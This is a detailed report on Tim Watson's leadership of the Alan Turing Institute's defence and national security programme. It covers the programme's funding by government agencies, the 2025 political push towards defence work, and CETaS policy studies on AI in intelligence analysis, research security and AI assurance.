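# Tim Watson and the Alan Turing Institute's defence and national security programme

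## Watson's role and how he describes the mission

Tim Watson is a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University who joined the Alan Turing Institute in January 2022 to run its defence and security research. The Institute (the Turing) is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. The government created it in 2015 as a joint venture between five universities and a public research funder. It is a charity based at the British Library in London. Its defence programme works with the Ministry of Defence, the intelligence agencies and other public bodies on the uses of AI in national security and on defending computer networks against attack.

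### The programme before Watson

The programme began four and a half years before Watson joined it. On 28 June 2017 the Turing announced a research partnership with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Research Professional News reported that Mark Briers would lead it as strategic programme director for defence and security. The partnership would also include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's science agency, and Joint Forces Command, which then ran capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force.

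The partners planned to work on data science methods, and listed intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust as further interests. They did not mention AI by name. The Turing began as an institute for data science alone and added AI to its remit only during 2017, according to its strategy document, *Turing 2.0* (2023). Watson inherited the ties with GCHQ and the ministry.

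### What Watson brought from cyber security

Watson has worked with government, industry and universities for more than thirty years, and has been a consultant to large telecoms, power and transport companies. Loughborough University's profile for journalists, *Professor Tim Watson*, lists the Ministry of Defence as the funder of his work on automated defence, meaning software that detects an intrusion and responds without waiting for a human operator. The ministry also paid for research on countering improvised explosive devices and on insider threats, meaning staff or contractors who abuse their legitimate access. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funding body, supported work on protecting critical national infrastructure (the energy, transport and water systems on which the country depends). The Foreign Office funded research on smart cities, vehicles and anomaly detection,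 and the EU funded projects on cyber crime.

GCHQ funded "AI-based synthetic environments and user simulators", which were closer to the Turing's business. A synthetic environment is usually a simulated computer network that researchers can attack and defend repeatedly, which nobody would allow on a power station's live network. A user simulator imitates staff logging in, opening files and sending email on the simulated network. Without this activity, an intrusion would be easy to spot, and an automated defence system trained only on a quiet network would probably raise false alarms on a busy one.

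Watson's biographies have shifted in emphasis over the years. The one that The Alan Turing Institute posted for AI UK, its annual showcase, calls him Programme Director and so presumably dates from before February 2024. It covers cyber crime, automated defence, insider threats, secure remote working and infrastructure, with no mention of AI in his research. In ICCT's *Tim Watson*, a profile at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, he has his newer Turing title, his research "combines AI and cybersecurity", and the GCHQ projects come first. Short biographies are weak evidence, and the work on automated defence may have involved AI all along. My best reading of them would still be

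 that Watson came to the Turing as a security specialist and that AI took up more of his work afterwards. He also chairs the Research Excellence Board of PETRAS, a UK research consortium on the security of internet-connected devices.

### From Programme Director to Science and Innovation Director

In the first post, Watson was in charge of what the Turing then called its Defence and Security Programme. Public accounts add little about the job, but a deputy's profile gives some idea of the work. *George Balston*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, describes Balston as Deputy Programme Director, leading a portfolio that applies data science and AI to national security, cyber security and defence. The profile is undated, so Balston may have served under Briers, Watson or both.

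In March 2023 the Turing launched *Turing 2.0*, a strategy that organised its work around three "grand challenges": health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security. The institute argued that the UK's many excellent research groups are rarely large enough to make a difference to a national problem, and often lack a way to put new ideas into use. It said a national institute could pick a few big problems and assemble the people and data for them. The strategy lists the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, GCHQ and MI5 (the domestic security service) together as one of the Turing's eight strategic partners, a category for collaborations that typically run for about five years.

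Eleven months later, on 14 February 2024, the Turing named four Directors of Science and Innovation to carry out the strategy, as UKTN (2024) reported. Watson took charge of defence and national security. Marc Deisenroth of University College London took environment and sustainability, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London took health, and Andrew Duncan, also from Imperial, took fundamental research. Deisenroth and Duncan came from university posts, whereas Watson had already run the Turing's defence work for two years.

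Watson's new post was broader than his old one, and he joined the Institute's senior scientific leadership team. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits ‘key milestone’ in AI strategy* reported that the directors would next map out priorities, or "missions", for their areas. They were to announce these later in 2024 and then deliver them with British and international partners.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Delivery Director*, a job advert from October 2025, describes in more detail how such posts worked after a restructuring. "Mission Directors" shaped the strategy of their missions and built relationships with government departments, research councils and universities. The Delivery Director would plan and run operations on their behalf, and sometimes stand in for them at meetings. The advert does not name Watson, but his post is very likely one of the Mission Director posts it describes.

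That same month the Turing announced a defence mission to develop AI tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack. The mission closely matches Watson's research, but this does not establish that he chose it, because *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025) attributes the programme to the Institute and quotes its chief scientist, Mark Girolami.

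### The staff letter about the appointments

All four new directors were men. The Guardian reported on 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after the announcement, that 180 staff had expressed serious concerns in a letter about the Turing's approach to diversity and inclusion. The Turing had about 440 staff later that year.

The signatories could judge the Institute against its own commitments. One of the ten principles in *Turing 2.0* is to embed equality, diversity and inclusion in everything the Institute does, and the document presents the Turing as a national leader on the subject. UKTN noted that the Institute had also published a report in 2023 on the gender imbalance in funding for AI companies. The staff objected to the Institute's approach to diversity, and their letter is not evidence about the quality of Watson's work. In December 2024, 93 employees raised gender diversity again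 in a letter of no confidence in the Turing's executive leadership.

### Sharing the work with Tom Jeffery

Watson leads the defence programme with Tom Jeffery, its Co-Director. London Tech Week's *Tom Jeffery*, an undated conference speaker profile, describes his job as leading the delivery of AI research and development for British and allied partners. Jeffery came from a long government career in foreign policy and national security, where he last led the delivery of disruptive technologies into government. Balston had also moved to the Turing from government, so pairing an academic director with a former official seems to be a long-standing practice of the programme.

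The profile does not mention Watson or explain how he and Jeffery divide the work. Their titles suggest that Watson sets the scientific direction and Jeffery manages its delivery, and Watson presumably has limited time for daily management because he has kept a directorship at Loughborough alongside the Turing post. That division is doubtful, though, because Jeffery's responsibilities include the AI for Cyber Defence team, which works in Watson's own specialism. The team works on autonomous defence of critical infrastructure with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on and supports cyber defence. It would therefore be a mistake to credit Watson with the team's results just because they match his research record.

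The leadership was still shared in July 2026, when the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised for a deputy lead at AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA), a defence AI research centre it had set up in April. The deputy would report to the "Co-Director D&NS", whom the advert does not name.

### Who holds the post in late 2026

Watson probably still holds the post, but this is unconfirmed. The best evidence is his Loughborough profile, which in July 2026 still listed him as Director of Defence and Security at the Turing. The profile also gives his newer Loughborough title, Director of the Cyber Institute, instead of Director of the Cyber Security Centre, so someone had updated it since early 2024. However, the Turing title it gives is not the one he received in 2024. The Turing's own AI UK profile is less reliable. It still lists Watson in his first post, above several lines of "lorem ipsum"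 placeholder text.

Horton reported in October 2025 that three of the Turing's directors, its chief technology officer and its chief executive had left in recent months. The article does not name the directors, and there is no basis for counting Watson among them. In July 2026 The Alan Turing Institute (2026) was looking for a Chief Scientific Officer to define its scientific direction and help decide where it puts its effort. That appointment could change how much freedom the defence director has, whoever it is. General searches turn up no page from autumn 2026 that names the holder of the post.

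### How Watson describes the mission

Leaving aside any evidence to Parliament, general web and news searches turn up only one statement by Watson about the purpose of the work. The three-sentence statement appears in Loughborough University's *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed*, from his appointment in February 2024. Watson calls it "vitally important work" to protect "people here in the UK and around the world" and "the places they inhabit". He says he looks forward to working with the other directors, the Turing's teams and its partners to "help make the world safer" with AI and data science.

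The same announcement gives the grand challenge a narrower aim, "protecting the UK and our allies from security threats". Carter's *Alan Turing Institute Appoints New Directors to Tackle Societal Issues* uses nearly the same wording, which suggests that the phrase came from the Institute.

Both versions rely on AI and data science, but the Institute's is meant to serve a state and its allies, while Watson's is meant to serve people anywhere. The difference hardly matters for much of cyber defence, since making a British power grid harder to attack leaves nobody abroad less safe. It matters more for intelligence and military work, where protecting the UK can mean spying on people elsewhere or using force against them. Watson's statement does not address that tension. It names no adversary, and the word "defence" appears only in his job title. Its mention of places is unusual for a statement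 about national security, though it would come naturally to someone who has worked on smart cities and infrastructure.

The Institute's longer explanation of the challenge, which Computer Weekly quoted, also raises competition between countries, a theme Watson leaves out. The Institute argued that networked systems and the sharing of private data create new risks, and that technology moves faster than law and policy. It concluded that the UK must stay ahead or "risk falling behind on the global stage".

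Watson's phrase about a safer world is close to the Turing's stated purpose at the time, "to change the world for the better", and Loughborough's pro vice-chancellor used almost the same words in the same announcement. People say warm and general things when they accept a job, and press officers often help to draft them, so none of this shows that Watson holds a more universal view of defence than his employer.

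The Institute's language has since become more national. In July 2025 the technology secretary asked it to shift its focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Job adverts in July 2026 still included the older purpose at the bottom. By September, the mission in The Alan Turing Institute's *Chief Technology Officer* advert was to "secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI". In October, George Williamson, who became chief executive in 2026, argued that the UK needs its own AI so that it does not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off, according to Stan's *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026).

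The defence programme's own recruitment has instead shifted towards practical use. In October 2026 adverts listed in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, the programme said it "builds capability that gets used, not just published" and sought engineers to turn research into tools for analysts. Watson may well agree, but his one statement predates these adverts.

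## How government bodies fund and steer the programme

Government bodies influence Watson's programme through research contracts and by putting pressure on the whole Institute. Defence and security agencies have worked with the Turing on the agencies' own problems since 2017. Ministers and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) control most of the Institute's public money, and in 2025 ministers began using that funding to push the trustees towards defence.

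### How a government problem becomes a research project

The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, a call for proposals from summer 2024, is the fullest public account of how the programme commissions work. Its subject was AI security, which means protecting AI models, their data and their training from attack, theft and tampering.

The Turing started the process by listing 39 topics in five areas. It told applicants that the work belonged to a multi-year programme run closely with government agencies. It did not name the agencies, but one passage in the call suggests that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was among them. The passage discusses a draft NCSC paper on the costs of security measures, then refers to what "our research" found. Either NCSC staff helped to write the call or Turing staff helped to write the NCSC's paper. Both would mean that the two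 organisations were working on this topic together before any university applied.

The Turing offered £50,000 to £200,000 a project, before VAT, and paid the full economic cost, which covers a share of a university's buildings and administration as well as salaries. UK research councils usually pay only 80% of that cost. In return, universities signed a service agreement with a schedule for delivering reports and software. The Turing did not disclose the total budget or which agency supplied it.

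Only UK universities and research institutes could apply. The deadline was 2 September 2024, the Turing planned to announce the winners two weeks later, and the longest projects would run from 1 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. The government's financial year also ends on 31 March, which probably explains the short timetable. Teams had to confirm that they already employed the researchers they needed. They could propose an extension to March 2026, but the Turing did not guarantee the money. The Turing asked for a theorist to lead each project and encouraged teams to report dead ends, but six months is a short time to pursue a mathematical idea far enough to learn something useful from its failure.

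A panel scored proposals on five equally weighted criteria. One of them, significance, also had a minimum score, so an otherwise excellent proposal would fail if it had little relevance to the call. Government stayed involved after selection through a "technical partner" from one of the programme's partner bodies, who would attend the first and last meetings. Some meetings could take place at a government site. Teams had to give the Turing monthly technical updates, an interim and a final report, a presentation, and any code they had written, with instructions for installing it.

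The research was unclassified and needed no formal security clearance, though the Turing could ask winners to go through baseline screening, the basic check government makes on its own recruits. Researchers could publish only with the programme's approval, which the Turing promised not to withhold unreasonably. Contract research often carries a condition like this. General searches turn up no list of the winning projects, so outsiders cannot tell how often the programme refused approval.

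The rules are stricter for the Turing's own staff. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Scientist, Defence and National Security* (2026), an advert for a post in the AI security team, requires applicants to be eligible for developed vetting, the level of clearance for people who need regular access to top secret material. The first duty in the advert is to "understand the problems of the Turing's partners". Cleared staff probably hear about the sensitive problem, then turn parts of it into general questions that uncleared academics can work on.

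### GCHQ, the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research

On 25 November 2024, eight weeks after the first of these projects could start, the government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). The partnership has £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the AI Safety Institute and the Turing among the partners, and reports that the government wants industry to contribute funding too. The Turing's contribution comes from Watson's programme, which LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes as delivering research for the laboratory's national security objectives.

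The 2024 call and LASR probably grew out of the same collaboration, though the evidence is circumstantial. The call does not mention the laboratory, and general searches found no document that connects them. But the Turing wrote of the AI security programme's "first year", so the programme was new in 2024. Ten of the call's 39 topics also concern testing advanced models for dangerous hacking skills and testing the safeguards on them, which was the AI Safety Institute's line of work. Even if the call and the laboratory share an origin, LASR's £8.2 million may not have paid for any of the 2024 projects.

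LASR is also one of the few places where GCHQ's current part in the Turing's work is visible. The others are GCHQ's formal partnerships and the NCSC's work on cyber defence. General searches found no figure for what GCHQ pays, no list of the projects it has asked for and no example of a Turing tool that its analysts use. An intelligence agency can't be expected to publish much of this, but without it outsiders can confirm that GCHQ takes part and cannot judge how far it sets the agenda or whether it gets value for money.

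### Dstl and the Defence AI Research Centre

In 2022 Dstl had a mandate to set up two "AI innovation hubs" at leading universities, to take new research to the point where the Ministry of Defence could develop and deploy it. Dstl awarded £4.16 million to Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, for a hub on preparing and using data, according to the government's register of contracts (Contracts Finder, 2022). This was presumably the Defence Data Research Centre, which a consortium led by the University of Exeter launched that June. The Turing's centre, which this contract did not fund, followed a month later and appears to be the other hub.

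Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* (2022) announced the Turing's centre on 14 July, as part of the new Defence AI Strategy. Its funding came through the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser. Dstl expected at least five to eight new academic posts from September 2022, and wanted the Turing to bring in expertise from universities around the country.

The research topics were basic, with obvious military uses. One was training machines without vast amounts of data, which matters when there are only a few images of an adversary's new vehicle. Others were war gaming, managing many sensors at once, and understanding the limits of AI models. Ethics was also a topic, and Dstl's Glen Hart said the centre would focus on "developing and applying AI ethically in defence contexts".

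The centre's output is unclear because general searches find no budget, evaluation or annual report, and no count of the posts it filled. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* still counted it among the Turing's existing defence work in late 2025, so it lasted at least three years. Its researchers may well have published papers under their own names. But the centre was the ministry's most visible commitment to the programme, and the public cannot check it against its original plan.

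Dstl also funds single projects. The most recent example is AiTASHA, a two-year, £1.25 million project to build AI that helps intelligence analysts decide which data to read first and what to collect next. Pathfinder International's *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence* reports that Richard Walters leads it at the Turing and that Dstl shares the cost with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds the Turing. The funders chose it at a "sandpit", a workshop where researchers who may never have met form teams and develop proposals on the spot. The government article *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes this "lock-in" format as a quick way to filter good research, and names four universities besides the Turing in the project. Dstl also supported an earlier Turing study on identifying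 chemical and biological contamination, which it describes in *AI and data science*.

### Peter Kyle's letter

The Turing also did a great deal of civil research. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to its chair, Douglas Gurr, to change that balance. Kyle asked the Institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as quoted in the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He also suggested changing its leadership to reflect these priorities. He wrote that the Institute should keep the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that further investment would depend on delivering his vision, and that the government might review its long-term funding in 2026.

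Kyle asked in his letter for defence projects to "form a core" of the Institute's activities, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*. That wording leaves room for other projects. Computer Weekly quotes a much stronger sentence, in which the Institute's non-defence activity "would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus".

In an answer on 10 July, the junior minister Feryal Clark said that the Turing was an independent organisation and was handling the realignment internally, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The Turing is formally independent because trustees run it, but it is a charity funded largely by the government, which limits its freedom to refuse the government. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing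 to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, replied on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the defence work and build closer relationships with the defence and security agencies at executive and board level. Civil research on health and the environment would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of the Turing's private and philanthropic funders.

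Innes stepped down in September, saying that the reorganisation was concluding and the time was right for new leadership. Whistleblowers had also complained to the Charity Commission about the Institute's finances and culture. According to Horton, Gurr said that a third party had investigated the claims and found "no substance" in them. The Commission closed the case in March 2026, giving the trustees formal advice without opening a statutory inquiry.

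### The 78 projects

In October 2025 the Turing announced its new science programme and said that it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit. Most of these cuts were probably under way before Kyle wrote his letter, although Computer Weekly presents them as a result of it. In March, Innes had described a "big strategic shift" to fewer problems. In April, three months before the letter, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had said that the Institute would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects, according to the BBC. That would have ended 82, slightly more than the number announced in October. Kyle added a direction for the smaller institute that would remain.

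The October programme moved only partly in that direction. It added the infrastructure mission and promised closer partnerships with the security agencies, but kept health and the environment as grand challenges. A member of the House of Lords then asked how the government would protect funding for non-defence AI research. In a reply recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, pointed out that the two civil challenges still existed and welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence, but gave no assurance about funding.

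### Blythe Crawford's review

The trustees also commissioned advice from Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore who had run the RAF's Air and Space Warfare Centre. Crawford was to work with defence and security experts on how the Turing could best support the government's AI ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence, and to report in November 2025. The trustees did not ask whether the Institute should support those ambitions.

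General searches turn up neither the recommendations nor any statement of which ones the trustees accepted. The Turing set up AIDA the following April, but no source credits Crawford with the idea.

While the review was due, Crawford left the Ministry of Defence after 34 years and joined Tiberius Aerospace, a defence start-up. Crawford told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy about the move on 17 November, the week after leaving the ministry (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The trustees' adviser had moved from one of the programme's main customers to a company that sells to the same market. There is no sign that this affected the advice, but it is a good reason to publish that advice.

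### UKRI's review and George Williamson's arrival

UKRI went further than Kyle in its midterm review of the Turing, which became public in April 2026. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the Institute with scientific excellence but concludes that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a "clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". That mission is hard to reconcile with the Institute's three grand challenges, two of which are civil.

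The panel also called for a more open way of setting priorities, a value-for-money framework agreed with the EPSRC, and the return of external scientific advice. It recommended giving "key stakeholders" representation on the board, but UKRI does not name them in its summary. If they include the ministry or GCHQ, the defence programme's customers would help govern the whole Institute.

UKRI left the next step to the Institute's incoming chief executive, George Williamson, who was due to start in May and produce a plan by September 2026 for independent assessment. Williamson had run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which builds equipment for the UK's intelligence agencies, so he came from the community that Kyle had told the Institute to get closer to.

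Williamson has made national resilience the Institute's main focus, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states. He called for British AI after the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, and Stan reports his warning that "political and commercial pressures" could cut the UK off again. He accepts that the Turing cannot match the budgets of the big AI companies, and proposes smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use. The Institute has begun to hire for this work. Its October 2026 advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers up to £115,000 a year. The post is in the fundamental research directorate, so at least some of the new national security agenda lies outside Watson's programme.

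There are early signs that the funders are happier. *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (Times Higher Education, 30 November 2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress". Their review may be the independent assessment that UKRI had promised, although the article calls it a midterm review, which was also the name of the spring exercise.

### Watson's part

Watson barely appears in this history. The 2024 call went out under the programme he directed but does not name him. None of the reports on Kyle's letter, the October programme or the UKRI review quotes him, and Girolami, Gurr and Innes spoke for the Institute in 2025. He may have advised them or Crawford, since defence was his area, but no source describes this.

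In May 2025, a peer told the House of Lords that three of the Turing's four science and innovation directors had resigned, according to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*. Watson was probably the one who stayed, since Loughborough still listed his Turing post more than a year later. If so, the defence programme kept its leader while the other three directors left, just as ministers were asking for more defence work.

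### The argument over the change

Supporters of the change point to the international situation. The government's 2025 defence review called for an immediate shift towards autonomy and AI, and Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that the country was in "an AI arms race against our adversaries". Mosley has a commercial interest, because Palantir has supplied software to the UK's armed forces. Kyle made a better argument in his letter, where he said he wanted the Turing to do research that companies and individual universities cannot or would not do. Defence research fits that description better than much civil data science does, because few university groups can handle secret data and a company has its own products to sell.

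Christian de Vartavan, who runs a blockchain consultancy, argued the opposite in Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*. De Vartavan wrote that defence AI needs special infrastructure, security clearances and operating rules, which a converted civil institute is "ill-equipped" to provide, and specialist oversight, which is harder to arrange inside a body with a broad public purpose. De Vartavan would have built a separate defence organisation and left the Turing to its original work. A reader, Peter Chambers, replied below the article that new institutes take a long time to set up, while adding a group to an existing one is quicker and less risky, and the group can be closed quietly if it fails.

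The claim about equipment is the weaker part of de Vartavan's case. The Turing had run a defence programme for eight years by then and was recruiting people who could pass the most demanding checks, and de Vartavan's own list of specialist defence bodies includes the Turing's research centre. Chambers's reply is a good argument for the defence programme as it stood in 2022, when it was a group inside a civil institute. But Kyle and UKRI later wanted to reorganise the whole Institute around that group, which is a bigger change and much harder to undo. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, doubted that the existing body could do the job at all, and said in July 2025 that the Turing should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported.

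No one has given a good answer to de Vartavan's point about oversight. UKRI's panel recommended "reinstating" external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that the Turing had let it lapse. Outside scientists with the right clearances could examine work that the public cannot see, and the Institute will need more of them as its secret work grows.

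## What CETaS does within the programme

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is the Turing's security policy research centre. The defence programme mostly produces technical research, but CETaS studies when officials should trust an AI tool, what rules should govern it and who should be responsible for its mistakes. Its stated aim is to give UK security policymakers sound evidence about new technologies, drawing on several disciplines.

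General searches turn up no account of why the Turing put such a centre inside a technical programme, but the likely reason is that ministers need help understanding technical results. A minister can make little use of a model that spots a suspicious pattern in millions of messages without knowing how often it is wrong. Engineers can measure the error rate, but someone else has to work out how to explain it to the minister.

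### Launch, leadership and money

The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022, five months after Watson arrived. The Stack's *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017* reports that it did so with the Oxford AI Network. techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) quotes Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, who called it "an innovative approach". The centre's first publications were an analysis of disinformation in Russia's war in Ukraine and a paper with RUSI on open source intelligence, which analysts draw from publicly available information.

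No source names a founder. Watson may have backed the idea, but the work probably began before he arrived, because five months is a short time to plan and staff a research centre.

By April 2024 Alexander Babuta was director of CETaS and also the Turing's Director of National Security and Policy. *Alexander Babuta*, a DGI conference speaker profile, gives what looks like an earlier title, lead for national security and technology policy within the Defence and Security Programme, so CETaS may have grown out of a policy theme that the programme already had. The centre also has roots in RUSI, where Babuta used to work. In 2020 Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald wrote a RUSI paper on AI and national security, and all three later wrote for CETaS. General searches do not confirm who directs the centre in late 2026.

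General searches find no published overall budget for CETaS, but its reports name the funders of individual studies. For example, the defence programme supported the 2024 report on intelligence analysis, and a research centre at Imperial College London supported the 2026 paper on AI assurance. The Turing's research repository lists CETaS under "Defence and national security", as shown in the staff entry *Anna Knack*. That formally puts the centre in Watson's area, though no source describes Watson choosing its topics or approving its reports.

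Topics can come from a direct commission or from regular contact with officials and companies. CETaS staff meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss new technology, according to *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026). The centre also runs a free network open to students, researchers and practitioners. The University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network* advertises membership as a way to get invitations to the centre's workshops.

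### The 2024 study of AI in intelligence analysis

The best-documented CETaS study began when GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) asked how analysts should tell the prime minister and other senior decision-makers that a judgement rests partly on AI. The JIO assesses intelligence for these decision-makers.

In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence. The government responded by creating a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for analysts across government. AI could bring the same problem back, because an analyst who does not know how a model reached its answer can't warn the reader about the answer's weaknesses.

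Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) carried out the research for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* from June 2023 to January 2024. They reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions in an invented election security crisis. The officials received assessments based on a fictitious but technically plausible AI system that sorted information into categories.

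Officials in the exercise varied widely in what they knew about AI, and those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which excluded others from parts of it. One participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." The officials wanted strong assurance that the system worked before they would act on its output. Across the study, decision-makers were more willing to believe AI when it identified an event than when it explained the cause, and they trusted it more when a conventional source agreed.

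Hughes and colleagues favoured using AI, arguing that analysts who refuse it may break their own standards, which require them to cover the available information comprehensively. But they also described ways it could mislead. A model tuned to familiar patterns might repeatedly search the same data and miss relevant information elsewhere. An early AI warning of an attack might stay in a minister's mind even after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower.

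They made six recommendations:

- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should write guidance on describing AI's uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI was involved.
- Assessments should stay readable for non-experts, with technical detail available on request.
- The government's Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
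- Decision-makers and their staff should get basic training in AI.
- Experts should offer short briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI.
- Government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence work.

The accreditation proposal seems to me the most important, because it is the only one that would directly test the systems. The reasoning behind the briefings is weaker. Hughes and colleagues suggested that the briefings might become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI, but people can get used to a system without it becoming more accurate.

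The study's sixteen participants discussed an invented system in an exercise, and may not have behaved as ministers would in a real crisis. Hughes and colleagues warned that participants may also have acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. The study did not cover attacks on the AI systems themselves or the use of AI to justify warrants.

The government responded on 23 April 2024, the day the report came out. In its news story, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings", and officials pointed to existing guidance on generative AI as a start. No later document accepting or rejecting the six recommendations appears in general searches. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee signed the report's foreword, so it reached the right people, but there is no public evidence that it changed what analysts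 do.

### The 2025 report on protecting AI research

In March 2025 CETaS moved from studying the users of AI to studying the universities that develop it. Its report, *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem*, examined how foreign states steal or misuse British research. CETaS led the work and wrote the report with academics from Cardiff University. According to DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*, it was billed as the first study of its kind to focus on AI.

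Besides stealing software, a state could learn about defence planning from the sensitive data used to train a model, and an attacker could use a tool for detecting misuse of AI to learn how to avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran in its account of the threat.

The researchers found that awareness of these risks was patchy and that academics had little incentive to follow the government's guidance, because universities reward publication, while checking a foreign partner takes time and brings no obvious career benefit. Academics also struggled to predict how someone might misuse their work, and had to vet partners without a clear view of current threats, according to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025). Neither Cardiff's announcement nor the press coverage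 explains how the team gathered its evidence, so readers can't judge how common these problems are.

The report made 13 recommendations to government and universities, several of which would give academics more help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would issue regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk, with support from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protection against threats such as espionage. The government would expand the Research Collaboration Advice Team, which helps universities check partners, and UKRI would offer grants for research security.

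Others would put new duties on universities. New staff and postgraduate researchers would take accredited security training as a condition of grant funding. Institutions would assess the risks of AI research before publishing it, and a trusted body such as UKRI would oversee a central record of risks and decisions, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*. TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research* adds that research-intensive universities would set up committees to help with the assessments.

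The proposals for more help are easier to defend. If academics lack a clear view of the threat, better information addresses that directly. A risk assessment before every AI publication would take far more time and depend on predictions about misuse that academics find hard to make. Megan Hughes, also the lead author of the 2024 report, acknowledged the trade-off when she called for "the right balance between academic freedom and protecting this vital asset".

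General searches found no government response to the 13 recommendations. The problem was still open 18 months later, when Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argued for a more systematic approach.

### The 2026 paper on AI assurance

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) took up the problem that worried the officials in the 2024 exercise. In *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, they studied who carries out AI assurance for the security agencies, the armed forces and the police. AI assurance means checking, throughout a system's life, that it does what its makers promise, complies with the law and suits its purpose, and then communicating the results. The researchers reviewed published material and held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies between August and October 2025.

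They found large differences between the security agencies, the armed forces and the police. Security agencies adopted AI early, when few outside firms offered assurance, so they built their own checks. GCHQ has released one of its tools, Bailo, for anyone to use. It stores AI models with a record of each one, which has to pass a technical and a policy review. The armed forces had "pockets of excellence" but lacked skilled staff and secure computing. Police forces were mostly at an early stage, and for live facial recognition they had paid the National Physical Laboratory to test accuracy and bias.

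Outside firms could fill some of the gaps, but buyers struggled to tell good firms from bad because nobody certified them. The firms often could not see the data or learn how the customer would use the system. Slow purchasing was another problem, and one government interviewee said that buying AI models the way tanks are bought would yield "one model a decade".

Karner and colleagues set out options, including certification for assurance firms, multi-year partnerships and trials on low-risk systems. One interviewee proposed that government set the standard, suppliers test against it, and government then check the result. This seems especially sensible because it would use the skills of private firms without leaving them to judge their own work.

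The paper's favourable verdict on the security agencies calls for some caution, because it was a government interviewee who said they "generally" do assurance well, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

The paper also has an economic purpose. Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance, which supported it, works on British competitiveness, and the college's *CSEP Cross-Institutional Partnerships* describes economic growth and AI safety as "mutually reinforcing goals". Karner and colleagues cite a government estimate that the assurance market could be worth £18.8 billion to the economy by 2035, up from about £1 billion in 2024, if the country removes the barriers to adopting AI. They intended the paper as groundwork for a larger plan, and general searches find no policy change attributed to it.

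### How AIDA differs

Three months after that paper came out, the Turing set up AIDA as a research centre. The January paper's author biographies already describe AIDA as a defence policy workstream led by Anna Knack, who was also a lead researcher at CETaS, and list Natasha Karner as a member of both. The Turing seems to have turned an existing team into a centre, and at least some of its members came from CETaS.

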